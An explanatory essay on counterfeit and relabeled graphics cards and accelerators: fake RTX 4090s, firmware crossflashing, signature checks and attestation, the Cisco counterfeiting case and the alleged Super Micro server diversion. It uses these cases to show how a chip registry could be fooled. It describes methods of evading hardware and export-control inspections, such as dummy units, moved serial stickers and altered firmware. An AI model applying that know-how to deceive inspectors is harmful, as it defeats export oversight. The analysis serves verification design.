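In June 2025, a customer sent four faulty RTX 4090s to a Chinese repairer known as Brother Zhang, having paid an overseas seller 10,000 yuan (about $1,390) for each. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* has the fullest account. Three of the cards had GPUs from RTX 3080s or 3090s, and none of those three would run. On a real RTX 4090, the small square barcode on the package is right in the bottom left corner. On the first fake it was slightly higher, as it is on RTX 30 cards, and the memory was fake too. The second had its barcode in the same wrong place and a scarred die. The third had a green package, and the metal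 frame around its die was too thin and did not sit flat. The fourth card was genuine and worked after Zhang replaced two memory chips and some capacitors.

Thubron notes in *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* that the forger had erased the engravings but left the barcodes. If Nvidia can look up these barcodes in its production records, it could probably tell what the GPUs originally were. Thubron also reproduces a post by UNIKO's Hardware, which says that one card, apparently the green one, had its barcode and capacitors in the right places. That card therefore showed neither of the two signs of a fake that repairers had been telling buyers to look for.

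Northwest Repair received another fake in April 2026, an Asus ROG Strix RTX 4090. The customer had bought it on eBay from a seller who said it came from a pallet of Amazon returns. None of Tony's test computers recognized it, and he measured many short circuits. That often means someone has removed the GPU and memory, but both seemed to be in place, and the board had none of the usual discoloration or leftover flux. The compound around the die looked rather dark, which he attributed to a previous owner's tinkering.

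Tony could confirm that the card was fake only under a microscope, where he saw a solder pad that didn't match its neighbors, some missing components, and memory chips that had been shaved and re-engraved. He then compared the GPU with a real GA102 from an RTX 3090, and according to Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing*, the two were the same apart from the engraving. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* says that the board was a genuine RTX 4090 board whose wiring doesn't suit this GPU, so the card could not have worked.

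Tony thinks only a graphics card factory could do work of this quality, but a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* thought a hot-air soldering station, an ultrasonic cleaner and some fake chips would be enough. The reader has a point, because the main difficulty in soldering a GPU is making every contact conduct, which wasn't necessary on this card.

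### Plastic, metal and empty boards

In March 2025, TechSpot reported that scammers had sold RTX 4090s with no GPU or memory chips. More recently, scammers have fitted cards with fake GPU dies. In June 2026, Brother Zhang paid 1,500 yuan (about $222) for a broken RTX 4090 and found that its die was a piece of plastic. The part number was correct, but the date code implied manufacture in 2030 and the die had no barcode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* adds that the lettering was in the wrong typeface and some capacitors were out of place.

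A better imitation turned up in Russia in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, a customer paid 30,000 rubles (about $350) for a bare RTX 4090 board as a repair project, and the lack of a cooler made it hard to test before buying. The repairer Viktor Veklich, known as Vik-On, examined it, and his team wondered for a while if it was an engineering sample. Dexter (2026), in *«Самая качественная подделка в истории»*, reports that the "GPU" was a metal blank on a board from an RTX 3090 Ti, and that Veklich could not tell the imitation memory chips from real ones. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026) reports instead that the memory was ordinary GDDR6, the chip was probably based on an RTX 3090 Ti, and the package was the wrong color. Dexter's account is probably more reliable because it is in the same language as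 Veklich's video.

Some sellers still ship cards without even a fake GPU inside. In September 2026, two buyers in Germany paid a total of about $5,000 for RTX 5090s that had no GPU or memory under the cooler, according to Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands*.

The table lists the signs that repairers used. To see most of them, an inspector has to remove the cooler, clean the die and know what a real one looks like.

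| Feature | Genuine RTX 4090 | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Part number on the die | AD102-300-A1 | The same |
| Date code | In the past | 2030 on the plastic die |
| Barcode | Bottom left corner of the package | Slightly higher, or missing; apparently correct on one June 2025 card |
| Capacitors around the die | RTX 40 layout | RTX 30 layout; apparently correct on one June 2025 card |
| Package and frame | Frame sits flat | Green package with a thin, loose frame |
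| Compound around the die | Present | Unusually dark, or missing |
| Memory chips | GDDR6X, 2 gigabytes each | Shaved, unlabeled, of the wrong type or fake |

All the re-engraved and imitation GPUs described here would fail as soon as someone tried to use them, so the sellers offered many of them as broken. Dexter explains that this gave the sellers an excuse for a dead card and attracted buyers who hoped to repair it or use it for parts. An inspector who accepts that an unresponsive accelerator has merely failed can be fooled in the same way.

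### What a repair bench can't measure

These cases show that people can re-engrave a GPU well enough to fool an experienced repairer for a while, but not how often it happens. The finding that three out of four cards were fake can't be treated as a general rate, because all four came from one customer who had bought faulty goods from one seller. Northwest Repair and Brother Zhang together account for most of the cases, and many of the news articles retell the same few videos. Heise online argued in 2025 that hardly anyone would go to such lengths for a handful of cards, which is plausible but is a guess about the forgers' costs.

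The cases also can't show that fakes never work, because people send cards to repairers when they are broken, and a working fake would seldom be among them. Some working fakes probably exist. Another reader of Tom's Hardware described buying an RTX 4080 Super from Amazon and receiving an RTX 4070 Ti, a cheaper model. The serial number on the card matched the box, and the buyer found the substitution by running GPU-Z. This is one unverified comment, but such a swap needs no laser or microscope, and the card would pass a check of its label and a power-on test.

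### Rebuilt cards that do work

The workshops that strip graphics cards are usually trying to save the GPU, and they are good at it. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and met independent repairers who took working chips off the dead boards of export-controlled GPUs and modified cards by hand to give them more memory than any version Nvidia sells. One interviewee regarded removing and remounting a GPU as no big deal. Gamers Nexus stresses that these are ordinary repair shops that sometimes get controlled hardware, and are not necessarily part of a smuggling operation.

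To move a GPU, a technician heats the board until the solder melts, then lifts off the package with the die still on it. The technician cleans the contacts, adds new solder balls (reballing) and solders the package to another board. Tom's Hardware describes how Northwest Repair moved the GPU and memory from an RTX 4080 Super, whose board was beyond repair, to the board of an ordinary RTX 4080. The replacement board came from China, where it had warped when someone stripped it, so the shop had to flatten it with weights on a heated plate. The shop also had to replace the chip that holds the video BIOS, because the new GPU needed the firmware for its own model.

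The resulting board had left the factory as an RTX 4080 but now carried a different model's GPU. A registry that listed it as an RTX 4080 would have been wrong from then on, even though nobody had forged anything.

The board left behind is the more serious problem for a registry of accelerators. The GPU is now on a board that the registry doesn't list, while the registered board keeps its valid serial number. If someone solders a dead GPU or a metal blank where the GPU was, an inspector who reads labels will count the accelerator as present. The serial number is genuine, so checking it against the manufacturer's records would not help unless the inspector also identified the GPU.

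Some traders already separate GPUs from their boards. Gamers Nexus spoke to a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China, in violation of American export law. The article does not cover what happened to the boards. If a registry had listed the cards by board, each entry would have referred to hardware that never needed to leave the country.

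A registry that listed device keys would track the GPU instead of the board, but it would still have to allow for honest repairs. Mein-MMO's *Technician saves a graphics card* describes a card so badly broken that the technician, Brother Zhang, found only the GPU worth saving. A data center with a board that damaged would have good reason to have the GPU moved to a new one. Unless the data center reported the repair, the mismatch between the old and new boards would look the same as one left by a smuggler.

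### Fake data-center accelerators

Repairing A100s (the H100's predecessor) and H100s is a substantial business in China. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* reports that workshops in Shenzhen charge up to $2,800 a card. Wccftech's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400* puts the maximum at $2,400 and attributes the demand to high failure rates among chips that owners run as hard as they can. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cites a report in Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, of a surge in A100s and H100s that firms strip and rebuild into custom systems for running AI models. Genuine accelerators are therefore already in use on boards other than their original ones. Because failure rates are high, a few dead H100s in a data center would not look suspicious.

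No public account of a counterfeit A100, H100 or H200 seems to compare with the RTX 4090 cases, in which someone opened the card and showed what was inside. One likely reason is that these accelerators are harder to imitate. The memory of an H100 sits in the package beside the die, so a forger can't assemble one from a dead GPU and loose memory chips. Buyers are also more likely to test such an expensive card before buying it.

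But fake AI accelerators would also be less likely to come to light than fake gaming cards. Owners of gaming cards send them to people who make videos, while a company that reported a fake H100 would have to admit that it had tried to buy one on the gray market. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. A forger might also be able to start from a card such as the CMP 170HX, a mining card with the A100's die, which modders had reportedly unlocked by August 2026 (KOCPC, *Best-value modded AI card appears!*, 2026).

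An accelerator with unofficial specifications may still be genuine. In *NVIDIA A100 “Ampere” GPUs With 7936 Cores Being Sold In China*, Zuhair described A100s on sale with 15 percent more computing cores than the official model and 96 gigabytes of memory. A forger would be unlikely to advertise a version that doesn't officially exist, and Zuhair thought Nvidia seemed to have shipped them. An inspector checking one against the official specifications would find no match, even though the chip was probably genuine.

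The closest thing to a suspected fake H100 is a pair of second-hand plug-in cards described in *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Their owner asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished after noticing that both reported the device ID 2330, which belongs to the server version, instead of 2331. Each card also had a warranty sticker over one of its screws, which the owner had not seen in pictures of other H100s. The cards otherwise looked fine.

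To have the GPU attest to its identity, the reply explained, the owner would need to use a processor that supports confidential computing (a mode that shields data while a chip is working on it), switch the GPU into the same mode, and run Nvidia's attestation software. A successful result would show with reasonable certainty that the chip was a real H100, but not that it was on its original board. The check would still succeed, the reply said, if someone had taken a GPU from a server board and somehow got it to work on a plug-in card.

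The owner might have learned more from the number of enabled processing blocks. A count of 132 would suggest a GPU from the server version, while 114 would suggest an ordinary plug-in card with the wrong device ID.

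## How firmware can make a card report another model

The device ID that puzzled the owner of those two H100s is weak evidence of a card's model. A computer accepts whatever ID a card returns and looks up the matching name. On some cards, part of that ID comes from data stored on the board, which someone with the right software can rewrite.

### From power-on to a name on the screen

Volunteers on the envytools project have worked out how Nvidia's GPUs from before about 2013 start up, and the project's page *PSTRAPS* describes the first step. When the power comes on, the GPU reads the voltage on some of its memory pins. Nothing else is using the pins yet, so resistors on the board determine whether each one reads as 0 or 1. These settings, known as straps, let board makers use one GPU design with different amounts and types of memory. On the later chips the page covers, six of the straps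 supply the last six bits of the device ID, so the resistors can select any of 64 neighboring IDs.

The GPU then takes more settings from the vBIOS. On many of these chips the firmware can replace a strap's value with a stored one, so new firmware can change the end of the device ID even if nobody touches the resistors. The vBIOS also supplies two subsystem IDs, one for the company that sells the board and one for its version of the card.

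Next, the computer scans its slots and reads these numbers from each card. For example, AMD's guide to identifying graphics cards lists the subsystem number 1043 for Asus and 1DA2 for Sapphire.

The computer looks up the card's name last, in a table it stores. NVIDIA's notes for its open-source driver identify some products by device ID alone and others by the device ID and both subsystem IDs. Many Linux programs use a public list copyrighted by Martin Mares and Albert Pool. It records the IDs that devices report, including mistaken ones. Two of its first entries are marked "wrong ID", and another is for a network card that is a relabeled version of a different product.

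The vBIOS file contains a lot of identifying text. For example, an RTX 5090 file that a user uploaded to the hardware site TechPowerUp includes the device ID 2B85 and a code for the board design and version, according to the site's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 32 GB BIOS* (2025).

The H100's two device IDs, 2330 and 2331, differ only in the last bit. On an older card, a single resistor could change that bit. The envytools page doesn't cover the H100, though, and newer chips may set the ID differently.

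Other information is fixed in the die. The silicon holds a code for its own design, which software can read directly, and the fuses determine how many processing blocks work. On recent gaming cards, the firmware also checks its own device ID against one embedded in the chip when the computer starts, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB to 48GB AI card*.

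| What the computer learns | Where it comes from | Can new firmware change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | The die; on older Nvidia chips, also resistors and the vBIOS | Partly |
| Board maker and version | The vBIOS | Yes |
| Model name | A table on the computer | Only by changing the IDs |
| Power limit and clock speed | The vBIOS, within limits set by the chip | Yes |
| Die design | The die | No |
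| Number of working blocks | Fuses in the die | Not on modern cards, as a rule |
| Amount of memory | Memory chips and the vBIOS | It can hide or reveal memory but not add any |

### Old cards sold as new ones

Forgers were altering firmware long before AI made GPUs scarce. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* describes many cards around 2010 that carried the wrong firmware to defraud gamers. Around March 2013, TechPowerUp added support in its GPU-Z program for a fake AMD HD 6850 that was really an HD 6450, a much weaker model.

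A better-documented case came to light in Germany in August 2014. The wholesaler Kosatec was supplying shops with cheap cards as GTX 660s with 4 gigabytes of memory, and the shops were reselling them. *Fake Nvidia GTX 660 boards appear in Germany* (bit-tech, 2014) reports that the German site Heise tested the cards and found they were GT 440s, from an older generation. Someone had altered the vBIOS so that the driver displayed the newer name. In the benchmark 3DMark, the cards scored less than a quarter of a real GTX 660's score.

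Kosatec said it had bought the cards in good faith from Point of View, a graphics card brand. Point of View could not find the serial numbers in its database and at first denied involvement. It later said it was investigating its own conduct and the factory in China that made the cards.

It isn't clear how the altered firmware changed the name. The device IDs of the two models differ in more than their last six bits, so the straps that envytools describes could not have changed the name alone.

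GPU-Z gained a more general test on October 12, 2018, according to release notes reprinted by Gizmodo Australia. The new version compared the chip a card was supposed to have with the one it was running, Notebookcheck explained. If the two didn't match, GPU-Z put "[FAKE]" before the model name and showed a warning triangle. Mott's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards* reports that, according to TechPowerUp, most of the fakes came from sellers in China but some reached the West through eBay.

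The release notes list 14 old Nvidia dies that forgers were relabeling. The newest, the GK106, dates from 2012 and is the die in a genuine GTX 660, the card that the German fakes had imitated. By 2018, forgers were using the GK106 to fake newer cards. TechPowerUp gave the example of a fake RTX 2060 with a GK106 inside, which the program could detect.

This test works well when the forger has used the wrong die, but it would be much less useful for accelerators that share a die. The H100 and H20 both contain a GH100, so a program would also have to count the working blocks or measure the speed to tell them apart.

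### What a signature on firmware proves

With the GeForce 900 series in 2014, Nvidia began using a small security processor inside the GPU, codenamed Falcon, to block altered firmware. Nvidia signs each approved vBIOS with a secret key, and the security processor checks the signature with a matching public key when the card starts. If someone has changed even one bit of the signed firmware, the check fails and the GPU does not start normally.

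HotHardware says the signature check eliminated the overwhelming majority of fakes, but not all. GPU-Z's list fits that account, because all 14 dies on it are older than the GeForce 900 series. Forgers were still relying on chips without the check four years after it was introduced. Those chips were also the cheapest, which may explain part of the pattern.

A valid signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware belongs on a particular board. The card or the installation software has to check that by comparing the IDs in the firmware with those of the hardware, and hobbyists concentrated on defeating this comparison.

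### Two results from August 2023

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled by Groundbreaking New Tools*, published on August 21, 2023, reported two different results from two hobbyists who had independently written software that got past Nvidia's restrictions.

Owners of cards up to the RTX 20 series, which came out in 2018, could now install firmware they had edited themselves and change the power limit, voltages and fan speeds as they liked. In the reader discussion of *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken*, however, the developer of one of the programs described full access to the generation before the RTX 20 series but only "half access" to the RTX 20 cards.

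On the RTX 30 and RTX 40 series, the signature check still limited owners to genuine, unedited firmware, but that firmware could now come from another company's version of the card. Someone with a basic RTX 4090 could install the firmware of a premium RTX 4090 with a higher power limit. Some owners of later RTX 4090s, which were limited to 1.07 volts, swapped firmware to restore the 1.1-volt maximum of earlier ones.

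If a chip runs edited firmware, a forger can give the card any identity consistent with its hardware. If it runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, the forger has to choose from those signed files, and the most obvious use is to make one brand's card look like another brand's version of the same model. A registry that recorded the board maker would then be wrong, but the swap would not make a cheap chip pass for an expensive one.

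One reader asked whether the software could change a card's description, ID and serial number so that it looked like another card. In reply to a related question, the author said that changing the chip's ID was difficult and depended on the security processor, and he declined to help with it. He said the security processor had blocked a small group that had experimented with engineering samples and with cards from Volta, a 2017 generation that Nvidia made mainly for data centers.

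### Newer cards and leaked firmware

The same boundary appeared in the RTX 50 series. *NVFlash for RTX 50 Series (Blackwell)* (BillyDaKidz, April 2025) describes putting firmware from two other versions of the RTX 5070 on an Asus RTX 5070. Both worked, but firmware from the RTX 5070 Ti, a higher model with a different die, did not, and neither did any edited file. Another forum member put firmware from a faster Gigabyte version on a basic Gigabyte RTX 5070 Ti, and the card's benchmark score stayed the same.

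These reports come from a few hobbyists, and one person's failure doesn't prove that others can't succeed. Workshops in China also depend on edited firmware to double the memory of the RTX 4090, which is good evidence that such firmware now runs on some RTX 40 cards.

The repairer Vik-On, who later examined the RTX 4090 with the metal blank, demonstrated the conversion. He moved the GPU and its twelve memory chips to a new board with room for memory on both sides, then added twelve more chips from broken cards. The RTX 4090's normal firmware doesn't support 48 gigabytes, so he installed a leaked, modified version. Tom's Hardware put the cost of the conversion at about $430, not counting the original card, while finished cards sold for around $3,320 in China. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that one sold in Russia for the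 equivalent of $4,400.

The modified firmware grew out of a repair technique. During the RTX 20 series, enthusiasts discovered how to switch off individual memory channels. A repairer could then salvage a card with one faulty channel and sell it with less memory than normal. This produced RTX 3090s with 20 gigabytes instead of 24, and RTX 3070 Tis with 6 instead of 8. Firmware modders later realized they could also use the method to add memory.

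Tom's Hardware does not explain how the leaked firmware gets past the signature check. Someone may have found a flaw in the check, or obtained a file that Nvidia's own systems had signed. The second possibility is worse for a registry, because a program that checked only for a valid signature would accept the firmware.

### AMD cards and the uncertain MI50

AMD's cards show more clearly what changing firmware does and doesn't do. The RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT, released in March 2025, use the same die, but the cheaper RX 9070 has 56 working compute units (AMD's term for processing blocks) and the XT has 64. Within a month, a member of a German hardware forum had installed the XT's firmware on an RX 9070.

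The card had been limited to 220 watts but now drew 317, and its clock speed reached about 3.1 gigahertz, above the official 2.52. It ran 15 to 20 percent faster than similar unmodified cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD RX 9070 vBIOS flash offers up-to 20% performance boost*. With further tuning, it could beat a standard XT. But TechPowerUp pointed out that it still had 56 compute units. The owner of a second card gained up to 25 percent in some benchmarks but only 8 to 12 percent in the game Cyberpunk 2077, according to HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 Flashed With XT BIOS Scores A 25% Performance Boost*.

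A speed test could therefore make this RX 9070 look like an XT, although counting its compute units would reveal the difference. These two models are unusually close, whereas no increase in clock speed would make up for the gap between an H20's 78 blocks and an H100's 132.

The closest case to AI accelerators involves the Instinct MI50, a data-center card that AMD introduced in 2018. It uses the same die as two other AMD cards, the Radeon VII for gamers and the Radeon Pro VII for workstations. In a TechPowerUp forum thread begun by Outhawk, *Help Flash MI50 to Radeon VII Pro*, one owner described buying an MI50 from a Hong Kong seller on eBay that reported itself as a Radeon Pro VII. The owner compared the card's firmware with a copy in TechPowerUp's archive and found them identical.

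He then installed MI50 firmware. The card no longer worked in his old computer, but in a newer one the firmware made it report the name "AMD Instinct MI50/MI60" and do double-precision arithmetic (the high-accuracy kind used in scientific computing) much faster than before.

It is hard to say which name was correct. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi writes that the cards sold cheaply in China as MI50s are "not real MI50s" but a hybrid of the MI50 and the Radeon VII, built for mining cryptocurrency. If this card was one of them, neither name was quite right, and a registry would have needed AMD's production records to decide what to call it.

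Other people in the thread believed that original MI50s check their firmware each time they start and are much harder to change. Outhawk's card also had some protection. He made it report as a Radeon Pro VII, but changing a single setting in the firmware file produced a signature mismatch error. The ordinary Radeon VII firmware gave him a black screen. Another member said he had converted several MI25s, an older data-center model, into WX 9100 workstation cards.

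These cases show that data-center cards have run under the names of workstation cards. They don't prove that someone could do the same to a current AMD accelerator, because the MI25 and MI50 are old and the thread relies on owners' accounts.

### What firmware can't add

Some readers of TechPowerUp's 2023 announcement asked whether an RTX 3080 Ti with RTX 3090 firmware would gain the RTX 3090's extra computing cores. Others replied that the fuses prevent this.

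Two decades ago, by contrast, ATI, which AMD later bought, used the vBIOS to disable parts of some chips, so owners of the Radeon 9500 could install different firmware and get something close to a Radeon 9700. One participant in the discussion recalled that ATI changed its methods once it realized how easy this was.

Makers still sometimes limit cards without burning fuses, as Nvidia did with the CMP 170HX, a mining card released in 2021. The card uses a cut-down version of the GA100, the die in the A100. Nvidia sold it with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory and slowed some kinds of arithmetic. In 2026, hobbyists released software that lifted many of these limits. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports that some cards then showed 64 or 80 gigabytes.

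The software unlocked memory that was already on the cards when they left the factory. Nvidia hadn't made it available, possibly because some of it had failed quality tests. Results therefore vary from card to card, and according to Digital Citizen, 32 to 40 gigabytes is a more realistic figure for reliable use. Second-hand prices still rose from $100–$200 to more than $1,000.

A user of Nvidia's developer forum rented eight of the unlocked cards in July 2026 and posted measurements in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic had risen from 0.39 trillion to 12.6 trillion operations a second. The 16-bit arithmetic that AI models commonly use reached about 163 trillion, roughly half of an A100's official speed.

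Software had not removed every difference between the unlocked cards and an A100. The CMP 170HX has only 4,480 working cores, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*, while an A100 has 6,912. The unlocked cards' 8-bit arithmetic also remained restricted, running 3.7 times slower than their 16-bit arithmetic, whereas an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. A short test of 8-bit and 16-bit speed would therefore distinguish an unlocked card from an A100, even if a forger had changed the name, the label and the reported amount of memory.

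Firmware can make a card look worse than it is more easily than it can make one look better. It can lower the clock speed or switch off memory that works, as the repairers did with their 20-gigabyte RTX 3090s. Someone in the TechPowerUp discussion stopped a GTX 285 from crashing by giving it the firmware from his GTX 280, a slightly lower model, and then ran the two cards as a pair for about two years. A benchmark can expose a weak card that reports a strong model's name, but it may miss a strong card that has been slowed to match the weaker model it reports.

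### What changes on a data-center accelerator

Accelerators need firmware updates, so a registry can't treat every change from the recorded version as tampering. AMD's maintenance updates for its Instinct MI200 accelerators replace the vBIOS and fix security flaws, and some apply only to certain models. A registry would need an up-to-date list from the manufacturer of the firmware valid for each accelerator.

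Firmware signing makes it harder to run unapproved firmware. But the chip checks the signature internally, and a remote registry can't see the result. The registry receives only what the data center's computer sends, and the holder controls that computer, so a device ID sent over the network is really the holder's claim. The holder can misreport the model without altering the card. Virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) can present a device under a different ID, and an administrator can edit the table of names or write a program that returns false answers.

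A device key avoids this problem because the registry can send the GPU a random number to sign with the key inside its die. The holder's computer still carries the messages, but it can't produce a valid signature itself. Changing the vBIOS on an RTX 3090 or an unlocked CMP 170HX can't give it a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to an H100. The attestation also covers the firmware, so it would show whether the chip is running an approved version.

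This makes firmware a poor way to imitate an H100, provided that someone requests a signature. The key doesn't help an inspector who only reads the model name from a screen.

### The counterfeit Cisco equipment

In one of the largest trademark-counterfeiting cases American prosecutors have brought, Onur Aksoy of Miami imported tens of thousands of network devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them as new Cisco products from at least 2013 until 2022. He ran at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 on eBay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024).

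Most of the devices were older, cheaper models, including some that previous owners had sold or thrown away. Counterfeiters in China modified them to look like newer and more expensive Cisco models. They often installed pirated Cisco software, and sometimes added components to defeat the software's checks, including one for a valid license and one meant to authenticate the hardware. They then added false labels, boxes and documents.

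The devices often failed, in some cases costing users tens of thousands of dollars. Hospitals, schools and government agencies bought them. A review by the government and private companies found many in sensitive military systems, including classified ones. They were in platforms that support the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters and the P-8, the patrol plane whose ice detector had contained remarked chips a decade earlier. Investigators also found them in flight simulators for the F-15 and the P-8.

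Aksoy continued for years after the authorities and Cisco had noticed him. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022. He filed false paperwork under the name Dave Durden, and his suppliers split the goods into smaller parcels. Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two with forged documents. When agents searched his warehouse in July 2021, they seized 1,156 devices with a retail value of more than $7 million, or about $6,000 each.

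Aksoy's companies took in over $100 million. The sentencing announcement puts the devices' retail value at hundreds of millions of dollars, while the department's case summary, *United States v. Onur Aksoy (Pro Network)*, puts the value of new and genuine versions at more than $1 billion. Aksoy pleaded guilty in June 2023, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

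Aksoy's prices were much closer to an accelerator's than the $270 or so VisionTech charged for a chip, and his suppliers evidently thought it worthwhile to add hardware to each device. They could defeat Cisco's authentication because it ran inside equipment they had in their possession. An H100's attestation leaves them less to tamper with, since the secret is in the die and the final check can run on someone else's computer. Many of Aksoy's customers, by contrast, relied on a label, a sealed box and whatever the device displayed.

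## How false parts could fill registry entries

A holder who illegally sells a registered accelerator still has to account for its registry entry. One way is to replace the chip with a stand-in that will pass inspection at the recorded address.

A stand-in for a registered chip can be very cheap. Aksoy's fake Cisco equipment had to run a customer's network, at least for a while, because the customer had paid for it. Nobody needs the stand-in to compute anything, so its cost depends only on the check the inspector actually makes.

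Leaving conscience aside, the scheme is worthwhile if

V > C + pL

where V is the extra profit from selling the chips illegally, C is the cost of the stand-ins, p is the chance that the check exposes them, and L is what the holder would then lose, including the risk of prison. More frequent inspections raise p only if the check can tell the stand-in from the real chip. A good replica passes the tenth count of stickers as easily as the first. A stricter check also raises C. If only the registered chip itself can pass, the holder has to keep the chip and has nothing to sell.

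### The Super Micro servers

The best-documented case involves whole servers. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Super Micro is not a defendant.

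*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

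New American export restrictions were due to start on May 13 of that year. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 and, as its orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. The indictment, as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, also accuses the defendants of pressing compliance staff to approve shipments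 and of using encrypted messaging to draft false answers to their questions. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to conduct an audit in 2024.

A more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had gone to China by then, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy units in Super Micro boxes. Gerut reports that Sun expected to need about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. After the audit, he texted Liaw that it had run smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and began placing new orders within days.

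The number 2,107 therefore comes from Sun's message, although EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the count to Super Micro's compliance team. The number of replicas is less clear. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers to thousands over the whole scheme, while Gerut writes of hundreds at this audit. If all 2,107 units had been eight-GPU servers, the count would have seemed to confirm 16,856 registry entries.

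The audit may not have tested the replicas very hard. According to the indictment, a Super Micro compliance employee was off site "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense during the audit. EconoTimes mentions one absent auditor, so colleagues may have been in the warehouses. If nobody looked closely, the episode is good evidence that an inspection can go ahead without a careful inspector, but only weak evidence that a replica can fool a careful inspector.

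In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer to conduct a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The group allegedly reused some of the August dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them. Heat softens the glue, so a sticker can be removed intact and put on another item. EconoTimes dates these preparations to December 18, the day before the visit. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

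The group probably had to change the stickers because the officer would compare individual serial numbers with a list. If so, the Commerce Department's check was stricter than a simple count, which any box would have satisfied, but the group needed little more than a hair dryer to prepare for it. The U.S. Attorney's Office calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it fooled the officer.

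The prosecutors don't give a price for the dummies. Even at $5,000 each, which seems high for a non-working case, 2,107 of them would have cost about $10.5 million, or 0.4 percent of what Company-1 spent on real servers. Reusing them in December spread that cost over two inspections.

Keeping the servers in warehouses also made the deception easier. An inspector can't query a server in a sealed box, and its owner can easily explain why it isn't running. But a company that had really bought $2.5 billion of AI servers would be losing money every month they sat in boxes. The false leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro had asked where the servers would run. A registry could treat long storage as a warning sign, or require a holder to unpack and start any stored server that an inspector picks.

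In May 2026, an outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently failed to detect a "Potemkin warehouse." That seems fair regarding the replicas, but the staff who put shipments on hold had noticed from the orders, rather than the hardware, that something was wrong with the customer.

### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, which cover conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction, so prosecutors must have added that count later.

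By pleading guilty, Sun admitted taking part in those conspiracies, but his plea doesn't confirm every detail in the indictment, and press reports of the plea don't quote what he said in court. The hair dryer, the crew of 100 and the name "Michael" therefore remain allegations. The hair dryer is the best supported of the three, because the Justice Department has released stills from the surveillance video that it says show Sun and the other broker working on the dummies.

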